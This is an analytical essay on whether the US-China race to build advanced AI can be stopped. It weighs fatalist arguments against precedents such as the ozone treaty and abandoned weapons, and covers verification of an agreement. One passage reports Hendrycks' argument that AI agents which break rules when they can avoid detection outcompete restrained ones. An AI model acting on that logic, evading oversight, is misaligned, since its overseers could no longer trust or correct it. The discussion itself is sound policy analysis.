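# Past successes in global coordination and the claim that the AI race cannot be stopped

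## The claim that competition cannot be halted, and what would count against it

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build increasingly powerful AI, and many of the people doing the work think the competition is dangerous. People disagree about whether the rivals could agree to stop. Those who think they couldn't argue that "if we don't build it, they will". The usual reply is "we banned CFCs". CFCs, or chlorofluorocarbons, are chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans that thinned the ozone layer until governments agreed to phase them out.

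In *The Narrow Path*, a talk given in April 2025, the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris described AI builders who see no international consensus against the present course and conclude "if I don't build it, someone else will" (Harris, 2025). He then listed races that people could once have called inevitable and that governments limited anyway: nuclear testing, heritable editing of human genes, and the production of the chemicals behind the ozone hole. Harris granted that AI "is much harder to solve than these examples", and added that nobody has really tried. People mean quite different things when they say that someone else will build it, and how far his examples count against the claim depends on which meaning they have in mind.

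### Three strengths of the claim

Coordination fatalism is the view that rivals cannot agree to stop a competition and keep to the agreement, so nothing anyone tries will change the outcome. People hold it in at least three strengths. The impossibility claim is that such a race cannot be halted. The improbability claim is that halting it is possible but very unlikely. The futility claim is that halting it is so unlikely that trying is pointless or harmful.

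The impossibility claim is the boldest and the easiest to refute, because it covers every race between rivals and a single true counterexample would disprove it. Its defender can still argue that other races may be stoppable but this one is not. That is a respectable position, but it needs reasons specific to AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, offered such reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", arguing that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, that authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped, and that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. The last reason could cease to hold if a way to enforce a halt were developed.

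The improbability claim is harder to undermine, because it already allows for occasional successes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that history holds fifty dangerous races and that a pessimist thinks rivals manage to halt one in fifty. At that rate, there would still be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the fifty ended in agreement. An optimist who puts the rate at one in five would be almost certain to find one. Finding at least one success therefore favours the optimist's rate by only about 1.6 to 1, and someone who started out ten to one for the pessimist's rate should still be a little over six to one for it. Several successes would move the odds further, as would one success in a race that closely resembled the race to build AI.

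The futility claim adds a judgement about whether the possible gain justifies the risk. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it fails. Trying is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. With a chance of one in twenty, the gain has to be more than nineteen times the loss. Whether it is depends on the kind of attempt. If diplomats talk and engineers work on ways to inspect data centres, little is lost by failing, and a one-in-twenty chance may be worth taking. If one country stops first and hopes that the others follow, failure could leave its least scrupulous rival in the lead. So a person can think an agreement very unlikely and still want governments to pursue it, while opposing any halt by one side alone. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer for readers who would like a slowdown,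 takes roughly this position. It explains why slowing alone fails and then goes through the methods by which two governments could check on each other.

### Fatalism and pessimism

Pessimists and fatalists both expect the AI race to continue, and their forecasts may be the same. But fatalists think it will continue whatever anyone does, so only pessimists have a reason to ask what would improve the odds. Harris makes the same distinction between calling something "inevitable" and calling it "difficult".

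Much of the commentary of late 2026 doubts that AI development will slow but doesn't rule it out. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published in September by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Connor Martin argued that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues, "Don't count them out either." The two presidents met in Shenzhen that November. The next day, as jacquesthibs (2026) recounts in *Trump on superintelligence*, Trump told reporters that they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI, while China's record of the meeting was short and added little. Trump's remark is weak evidence that either country will hold back, but it does count against the idea that restraint is no longer open to discussion.

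Amodei's own position shifted during the year. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, and listed coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", as the last of three steps. He says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so the shift is smaller than it looks. But he was now proposing to work towards part of an outcome he had described in January as out of reach. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that people's choices change the size of the risk.

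### Why rivals race when they would rather not

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and each country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and all of them end up with a result they like less than another they could have had.

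Game theorists study such problems with small tables. Take two rivals, A and B, each of whom either holds back or races. The numbers show how good each outcome is, A's first and then B's, and higher is better. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

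If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side gains by breaking it.

In a stag hunt, the two highest payoffs change places:

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
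| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, and to race if B races. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together, or a hare each on their own. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint is rational for the two governments only if each is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman thinks that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

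In the stag hunt, an agreement has to reassure the parties, and it may need little more than verification, the means by which they check on one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, it must also punish cheating. With the numbers above, a side that races alone gains 1 over mutual restraint, so the penalty it expects for cheating must exceed 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty itself must exceed 2. A penalty of that size turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

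The slogan "if we don't build it, they will" does not settle which table describes AI. It concerns only the right-hand column, where the rival races, and racing is the better reply there in both tables. The tables differ in the left-hand column, so to choose between them we need to know whether a government or a company would still race if it were sure that the others had stopped.

Some evidence suggests that the heads of AI companies would race even if their rivals stopped. In The Diary Of CEO's interview *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), Harris said that people at the top of the industry believe the winner will take everything, and that if they do not get there first, someone with worse values will. This account is second-hand, and the fear of someone worse is again a fear of what happens if rivals keep racing. But the belief that the winner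 takes everything would tempt a company to race alone.

Others think the race offers no real prize. The researcher Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that somebody can at least win a classic arms race, whereas the winner of this one may be the advanced AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because a neighbour might. Similarly, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), argues that leaders who saw the race as suicide would sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it. That follows if leaders do come to see the race that way, but a leader who thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous still faces the prisoner's dilemma.

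### How a belief in inevitability can bring the race about

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning about talk of a race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They treated such talk as a danger in its own right, alongside an actual race, and named two likely harms: developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a higher risk of conflict.

The stag hunt shows how believing that a race is inevitable could cause one. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B will hold back. That is above the two-thirds threshold, so A holds back. Then A's advisers become convinced that a race is inevitable, and A's estimate falls to 50 per cent. A starts to race, and B sees this and races too, as the advisers expected, even though neither side's aims have changed.

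According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the United States ran this risk. In July 2025 the paper found no true race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can. Governments were investing relatively little, talent still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models for anyone to download. An American rush to build AGI might therefore start the Chinese rush it was meant to answer. The evidence from 2025 is now dated. By November 2026, jacquesthibs reports, the heads of Chinese AI companies were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This may mean that the race was coming anyway, or that the belief in a race had begun to cause one, and it is hard to see how an outside observer could tell which.

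*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that technology companies amplify the fear of falling behind because it keeps regulation away. The companies could still be right, and their motive is not evidence of what China will do.

All this applies only to the extent that the situation resembles a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, A races whatever it believes about B, so calmer language would change nothing. But fatalism can also fulfil itself in another way, in both games. If officials are sure that no agreement can hold, they don't fund work on how to inspect data centres or count chips, and the lack of those tools is then taken as proof that no agreement can hold. Amodei's case in January rested partly on the lack of any enforcement mechanism. Six months later, *Pacing the Frontier* started from the same problem and asked the government to help create one.

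### What a counterexample has to show

Many technologies could have been built but were not. Matthijs Maas, who works on the law and governance of AI, lists dozens in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), and notes that many people at the time thought their development inevitable. The list is good evidence against the idea that whatever can be built will be. Most of it is not evidence against coordination fatalism, which is a claim about rivals and agreements. A case has to meet four requirements to count against that claim.

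A case of restraint counts against the claim only if there was something to gain by racing. Edward Teller, the physicist behind the American hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It was never built, but it is hard to say what anyone would have gained by building it.

A past case counts against the claim only if there were rivals. Maas's examples include a 250-year firearms ban under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, but they ruled a country at peace and largely closed to foreigners, so nobody was ready to overtake them.

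The rivals must in fact have held back, which is more than signing a paper that says they will.

Finally, an agreement must have helped to cause the restraint. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, without a treaty that forbade it. Weather warfare fails this requirement less obviously. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before the 1977 treaty against such weapons. Agreements can meet this requirement to different degrees. Scholars use the term "depth of cooperation" for how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so disputes on this point are usually about inference, and people who agree on every date can still disagree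 about how much a treaty mattered.

Four cases come up often because they seem at first to count against the claim. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments first cut and later banned the production of CFCs, though this may have cost them little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, prohibits nearly every state without nuclear weapons from acquiring them but leaves five powers with theirs. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapon but has no inspectors. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, but whalers had already killed most of the large whales by the time it took effect in 1986.

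## The case that the AI race cannot be stopped

People who think the AI race cannot be stopped usually know about these four agreements, but they make four main arguments that AI will go differently. A small lead in AI may be worth so much that no treaty could survive the temptation to cheat. A country without superintelligence could not deter a rival that had it. Competition rewards whoever holds back least. And the nuclear treaties, the precedent people cite most, depended on conditions that AI lacks. Some of the people who developed these arguments draw a milder conclusion than that the race cannot be stopped.

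### A prize too large for a treaty

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against a treaty in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever reaches superintelligence first, even by a year or two and perhaps by only a few months, gains a decisive military advantage.
2. A state that had promised to hold back could start a secret crash programme and get there before the others could respond.
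3. Any government that takes AI seriously enough to want a treaty will also see how much it could gain by breaking one.
4. So each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to be tempted too, and the treaty would not be stable.

The dash in the second premise is known as breakout, a sudden move from compliance to the forbidden capability before others can respond.

Aschenbrenner supports the first premise with the Gulf War of 1991. A US-led coalition, with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 in a 100-hour ground war. He expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the gap between the coalition and Iraq. He thinks such a lead would even let a country destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be fired,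 for example by tracking submarines and sending tiny drones to sabotage launchers. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), arguing that a nuclear power has many ways to protect its weapons and that no attacker could test such a strike in advance.

Aschenbrenner supported the second premise by arguing that China was closer than it looked. It could already make good enough chips, and in a decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal what it lacked, and he thought somebody could pass on the key algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call.

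Aschenbrenner thinks some arms control can be stable. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts, but each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have changed little. If two countries have 5,000 warheads each, another 100 hardly affects the balance, but if neither has any, a country that secretly builds 100 gains a monopoly. He thinks a halt to AI would resemble the second case, because everyone would be holding at a low level while the technology moved quickly. He cites the limits on armaments after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty, as agreements that made a similarly fast-moving situation less stable.

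If Aschenbrenner is right, the threat of a penalty could not enforce such a treaty, because the gain from cheating is enormous and nobody can punish a state that has already won the race. Inspectors would have to find the secret programme while it was still running.

Similar views had reached Washington by the end of 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

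### No way to strike back

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons safe from attack to destroy the other in return. Neither had a good reason to strike first. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nothing like this could work for superintelligence. He is no friend of the AI safety movement, but he adopts its assumptions for the sake of argument:

1. Nuclear deterrence works because a state can build the weapon, leave it unused and fire back if someone attacks.
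2. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, nobody can build one and leave it unused. Building it is the same act as firing it.
3. A state that has held back therefore has nothing to retaliate with, and it has no time to build anything once its rival's system is running.
4. The rival's system might do what its makers want, and then the state that held back has lost for good.
5. So unless disaster is much more likely than not, each side should race.

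Ash concludes that we could not leave the race even if we wanted to, because "there is no pause button". (How likely disaster has to be before holding back makes sense also depends on how much worse disaster is than victory is good.)

An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from the two governments' point of view. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other getting it first even more. The essay argues that states, unlike ordinary companies, would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, because everybody shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize.

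Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it. If China is certain to build one, Americans face that risk whether or not their own government also builds one. The American government can then affect only who wins in the other 70 per cent of cases, so it races. This reasoning depends on China being certain to build one, because if China had stopped, an American programme would create the risk.

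### Competition rewards those who hold back least

Arguments from competition don't need a winner who takes everything. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argued that natural selection would shape AI much as it shapes animals. Selection does not need genes or intentions. Hendrycks uses three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and find that customers adopt some more than others. The selection argument then goes like this:

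1. AI systems, and the companies and states that use them, differ in how far they restrain themselves.
2. Those that restrain themselves less have more options, so they tend to do better.
3. Rivals copy whatever does well, and those who refuse to copy lose ground.
4. So the least restrained spread and displace the rest, whatever most people would have preferred.

Hendrycks compares an AI agent with the rule "never break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent may rarely break the law, but it does better than the first when it can do so without getting caught.

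A small advantage in growth can let a minority catch up with a much larger group if it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 per cent of a population holds back and grows by 10 per cent in each round of competition, while the other 1 per cent doesn't hold back and grows by 20 per cent. The two groups will be the same size after about 53 rounds, even though the restrained group never shrinks and none of its members give up restraint. That would take about 53 years if each round lasted a year, but less than four and a half years if each lasted a month. Hendrycks expects the generations of AI systems to become far shorter than a month.

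He cites the history of AI as evidence that this has begun. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Twenty years later, AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself. It was much stronger than Deep Blue but harder to understand. Large language models then picked up abilities that their makers had neither planned nor predicted. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that competition favours selfish systems, because customers also want AI that behaves well.

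Pressure can also push people to take risks knowingly. Hendrycks imagines wartime commanders who think they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy, but are certain to lose the war if only the enemy does so. They may well accept the 10 per cent risk.

Allan Dafoe, who now heads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, reached a related view through the history of technology. Scholars in that field have long argued over technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and shapes society, and many use the term only as a criticism. Dafoe noticed that scholars who study the daily decisions of engineers and officials tend to find people making choices, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that nobody seems to have chosen. In 2015 he argued that both can be right at their own scale,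 and that military and economic competition may connect the two. In his view, people can choose how to live with a technology for a while, but competition limits which of those choices last. In 2025 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that technology merely opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

His main example is the end of the isolation that had protected Tokugawa Japan's firearms ban. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons, and said he would return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan had a new government that set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Competition doesn't usually have to go as far as sending warships, because governments and companies imagine what a rival might do to them and adapt before it happens. Dafoe compares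 them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the plane to crash.

Neither Hendrycks nor Dafoe concludes that nothing can be done. Hendrycks says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on. He cites the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that nations can agree to limit risks, and he ends by urging companies and countries to cooperate on AI. Dafoe thinks that with enough global coordination, people could use even imperfectly controlled AI only where it was safe. He adds that military competition has declined a great deal in modern times. The selection argument leads to fatalism only if nobody can suspend the competition for everyone who matters, for as long as it matters, and neither of them argues for that premise.

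### What nuclear treaties had that an AI pause would not

Hopeful people often mention nuclear arms control. In 2026 one online critic listed seven reasons why it is a poor guide, and summed them up by saying that the nuclear treaties came after somebody had demonstrated the bomb, whereas an AI pause would have to come before superintelligence exists. Six of the seven are easy to set side by side:

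| | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Explaining the danger** | A bomb can destroy a city | The argument is long and abstract, and easy to mock as science fiction |
| **Commercial value** | Companies did not sell bombs for profit | The same technology writes software and helps to find drugs |
| **A natural limit** | Beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb is no use | More intelligence stays useful |
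| **Expert opinion** | Nobody doubted that the bomb existed | Leading researchers disagree on whether superintelligence is near |
| **Detecting a cheat** | It is almost impossible to hide a test explosion | Forbidden work can look like ordinary use of a data centre |
| **Warning** | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Perhaps none until it is too late |

The seventh is that AI already changes faster than politics does, and that the gap will grow.

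The row on commercial value concerns dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. A ban on a weapon costs the economy little, but a halt to AI would cost more each year as more businesses came to depend on it. The row on detection covers two problems. A better algorithm leaves no physical trace, so inspectors might need to watch researchers at work to notice one. Governments would also first have to agree on what counts as cheating. They could limit the amount of computation, the size of a model or its scores on tests, but a model can be dangerous in one respect and harmless in the others, any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and companies would look for ways around it.

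Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, give another reason to expect trouble with inspections. Nuclear weapons infrastructure is visible and fairly separate from the rest of the economy, but military and civilian uses of AI are deeply mixed and often work in the same way. Inspectors with enough access to detect cheating would therefore also see military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

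The comparison assumes that rivals managed to limit nuclear weapons because of the conditions in the middle column, and that AI lacks those conditions. If so, the nuclear treaties give us little reason to expect an AI pause. This doesn't show that a pause is impossible, because governments might manage one in some other way. It also doesn't address the other precedents, including CFCs, which companies sold for profit.

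### How much of the case is about AI

The selection argument applies to any technology that gives its users an edge, so it is the easiest of the four to test against history. If rivals have ever left a real advantage unused for a long time, either competition is weaker than the argument assumes or people can suspend it.

Aschenbrenner's argument applies wherever a small secret lead would be decisive. He says a world with no nuclear weapons would have the same problem. The part specific to AI is his forecast that superintelligence would speed up research so much that a lead of months could be decisive. Ash's argument applies only to superintelligence, and assumes that nobody can build one and keep it in reserve. A government that expects to test a superintelligence safely in a closed laboratory has no reason to accept his second premise. The comparison with nuclear treaties is meant to be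 specific to AI, although several of the obstacles on the list, such as profit and hidden cheating, also apply to chemicals and microbes.

Arguments that depend more on features unique to AI are harder to refute with past treaties, but they also rely more on forecasts about a technology that nobody has built yet.

The arguments also don't fit together perfectly, so a fatalist can choose among them but can't simply combine their force. If the winner of the race takes everything, competition between states ends, and so does selection between them. Hendrycks, by contrast, expects many AI systems to develop side by side. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get far enough ahead that it can slow down without losing its lead, but the selection argument suggests that a leader that slows down will lose out if the race is still close.

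### Fatalists and people who doubt a treaty

Of the people discussed here, only Ash is plainly a fatalist. Aschenbrenner claims that closely matched rivals can't agree to stop. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" and thinks the odds of a good one are slim, but he wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He says that the nuclear powers took this path with nuclear weapons, and that it is the only one shown to work. He would also use a lead to slow down, for example by delaying six months at a critical moment to make sure the systems were safe.

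The Lowy Institute essay says the present race has a fatalistic feature, yet it ends by calling for a fundamental restructuring of the game. Vaynman and Volpe expect traditional arms control to fail, and propose that leading states and companies form a cartel. Its members would agree on standards that make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, and would shut out those who refused. The volume's editors say that its papers, taken together, don't accept technological determinism. One of them, by Sarah Kreps, argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do invites miscalculation. Her argument is about safety and doesn't show that the race can't be stopped.

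### What would count as a counterexample

None of these writers names a historical case that would change their mind, but their arguments imply what such a case would look like.

Aschenbrenner's footnote on arms control comes closest to spelling out what a precedent would have to look like. Cuts to large arsenals don't count, because both sides kept plenty of weapons. The agreement must have held even though the rivals gave something up completely, or nearly so, while the technology was changing quickly and a secret programme could have overturned the balance. Ash also requires that the rivals had no other way to strike back, since a state that gives up one terrible weapon but keeps another can still deter cheating.

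The selection argument is harder to test because it has no time limit. Japan's isolation lasted some two centuries before Perry arrived, so a defender of the argument can always reply that competition has not yet caught up with a successful treaty. The argument becomes testable only if its defender names a period. For AI, the period that matters may be fairly short. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of two years instead of two months could make all the difference to safety, and a treaty that gained two years might be worth having even if it later collapsed.

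The comparison with nuclear weapons requires the hardest kind of precedent, in which rivals agreed to hold back a profitable dual-use technology before it had done visible harm, even though cheating was hard to detect. Past agreements may have overcome some of these obstacles separately. A sceptic can accept all those successes and still doubt that governments could overcome every obstacle at once.

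## The case that history shows it can, and a more cautious reading

The usual reply to these arguments starts with a list of technologies that people expected but nobody built. Maas's list, in his Verfassungsblog essay, runs from French hovertrains to missile defences in orbit. He uses it to take what forecasters call an outside view. Before asking what is special about AI, he asks how often people have given up a technology that looked valuable. He finds that restraint has been more common than states' interests would lead us to expect, and probably more common than the record suggests, since people tend to forget weapons that nobody built.

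Confident readers of such lists conclude that rivals could stop the AI race too. More cautious readers, including Maas, think that restraint works under certain conditions and that we have to check whether AI meets them.

### Four technologies that governments gave up

Radiological weapons, or "death dust", were meant to scatter radioactive material over an area to make it deadly without a nuclear explosion. American scientists took up the idea during the Second World War, and the army tested such weapons in the Utah desert after the war. The material was expensive to make and decayed in storage, and an ordinary atomic bomb did more damage. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against radiological weapons. The talks failed, but both countries had long since lost interest in the weapons.

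Teller described his ten-gigaton bomb to the US government's nuclear advisers in 1954. It would have been 200 times as powerful as the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961. Maas doesn't explain why it was never built, but the advisers were unimpressed, no aircraft could easily have carried it, and missiles soon made small warheads more useful than big ones.

Nuclear-powered aircraft came closer to existing. American engineers spent fifteen years and about a billion dollars trying to build a bomber that could stay in the air for days, and one test plane flew with a working reactor on board, though ordinary engines powered it. A shield thick enough to protect the crew was very heavy, and a crash would have spread radioactive debris. In December 1958 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already flight-testing a nuclear bomber. The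 report was wrong, but Americans couldn't be sure of that, and such news is supposed to make a race unstoppable. President Kennedy cancelled the programme anyway in 1961, by which time long-range missiles could do the same job.

Weather modification is the only one of the four that a government used in war. From 1967, American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos, to lengthen the monsoon and wash out the roads. Nobody could show how much rain this added. Journalists exposed the operation, and the Senate called for the treaty that followed. The treaty forbids hostile uses but allows peaceful ones, so governments still seed clouds to help farmers. It shows that states can ban the military use of a technology while keeping its civilian use, at least when the military use is of doubtful value.

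In all four cases, the technology turned out to be worth little to the people who gave it up. A fatalist can accept all four and still say that nobody gives up a technology that works. Maas thinks people looking back too readily assume that a rejected technology never had a chance, when officials may have turned down something promising because of its risks. His best evidence is the American decision not to pursue several space weapons, which he attributes to concerns about risk and treaty commitments. One was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit that would have broken a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Even there the causes are mixed, because the Soviet Union had collapsed by the time Washington cancelled the plan in 1993.

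### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helped to found, has collected cases that avoid this objection, in which people held back from using a technology despite a strong incentive to use it. It studied three at length: geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials. Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might cool the planet cheaply. In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. No government used challenge trials to speed up the first covid-19 vaccines, although weeks of delay meant many more deaths.

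These technologies were very valuable, so the cases count against the idea that people always take what is profitable. They are weaker evidence about how rivals behave, because regulators, ethics committees and public fear held people back mostly within one country at a time, without a treaty. Nuclear power is a harder case for the selection argument. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s, while France went on to get most of its electricity from them, yet France did not overtake the United States. Perhaps the advantage was too small to matter, since Americans had plenty of coal and gas.

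Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, adds human cloning to the usual examples and concludes that "inevitable" describes a choice, not a law of nature. Cloning is an odd example of coordination, because scientists have held back even though governments tried and failed to negotiate a worldwide treaty against it.

### Whether a handful of people could arrange a pause

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, leaves history aside and asks who would have to agree to a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all said that AI poses a huge risk to humanity. Grace doubts that a pause would fail to happen if the four talked and decided they wanted one. She thinks they could win over the other people they needed and work out how to check on one another. China's leader would also have to agree, and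 she asks whether the obstacle there is that nobody has his phone number, that he is beyond reason, or that the four have nothing he wants. She points out that one of the four is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation.

This is a useful challenge, because anyone who calls a pause impossible should be able to say who would refuse and why. But a chief executive who stopped might lose his investors or his job to somebody less worried, and other companies could hire his researchers. Grace's argument also assumes that the four have decided they want a pause, and in January Amodei had called the idea of stopping untenable. She may have shown only that they are able to coordinate, not that they are willing to. That would still weaken the fatalists' case, but it would give only modest comfort to anyone who wants a pause.

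Matthew Barnett, replying to Sharpe, doubts that there is a coordination problem in the usual sense. He uses a model by the economist Chad Jones in which people weigh faster growth against a one-time risk of extinction. Unlike a factory that dumps its waste on the neighbours, a company whose AI kills everyone would suffer the harm too. The benefits, such as higher incomes and better medicine, would reach nearly everybody. Companies may therefore be racing because they think the risk is worth taking. If so, a treaty is irrelevant, and evidence that the risk is larger than they believe would stop them.

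Barnett's argument depends on the benefits being shared as widely as the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company that races adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which everybody would lose 100, and also brings everybody benefits worth 6. Each racer then leaves everyone, including itself, 4 worse off on average, so no company wants to race. If each company that races also wins a private prize worth 5, racing leaves it 1 better off whatever its rival does, but if both race, each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had. A fairly modest private prize is therefore enough to create a prisoner's dilemma.

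Carl Shulman, another reader of the same essay, thinks the governments of the United States and China could forbid their companies to race if they took the danger seriously. Recent events support him about the American government. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to switch both off. But Shulman opposes a slowdown by the United States alone, because a narrower lead would leave less time for safety work at the end. He compares it to nuclear disarmament, where he favours agreed cuts but would not want NATO to destroy its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. A commenter replied that China might relax if America did, or might slow down anyway because it copies American models. Shulman agreed there was some truth to the last point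 but still expected the gap to close.

### The precedents in the opinion pages

Prominent people outside the field have also begun to appeal to history. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, wrote *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* for TIME in September (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). They argue that the world has governed global risks before, citing nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, rejects the claim that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety and holds that there is "nothing inevitable about how AI develops".

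Governing a risk is a lesser achievement than halting a race, though. Governments regulate nuclear weapons, but nine countries still have them. The great success against infectious disease is the eradication of smallpox, on which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War. But neither country gained anything from an outbreak. Their cooperation shows that enemies can work together against a common threat, but it doesn't show whether they would give up something they both wanted.

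*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, an essay from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, has a longer list of the same kind, which includes the ozone layer, climate change and two recent United Nations agreements, on cybercrime and on the oceans. The essay treats AI as a stag hunt and infers that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. The cybercrime and oceans agreements are weak support for that inference, since neither required the great powers to stop anything they thought vital.

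Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and he cites past successes as precedents. In TIME's *THE AI BAN WE NEED* (2025), his example was the ozone hole, which grew and then stabilised after the world acted together. By June 2026 he was relying more on the example of nuclear weapons. He argues that nuclear weapons and superintelligence both need a large industrial process that others can see. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite photographs. Governments could therefore watch one another, and could respond with sanctions or export controls if an outsider tried to build superintelligence.

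When people say that Washington has no appetite for such a treaty, Miotti answers that they said the same about nuclear nonproliferation, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the nonproliferation treaty limits who may have nuclear weapons, while many people think that states have refrained from using them out of fear of retaliation. That fear would do nothing to stop a race to superintelligence if Hunter Ash is right that nobody could strike back. Miotti's argument from the supply chain is better, and it doesn't depend on the nuclear precedent. It holds as long as advanced AI really does need chips and buildings that governments can find.

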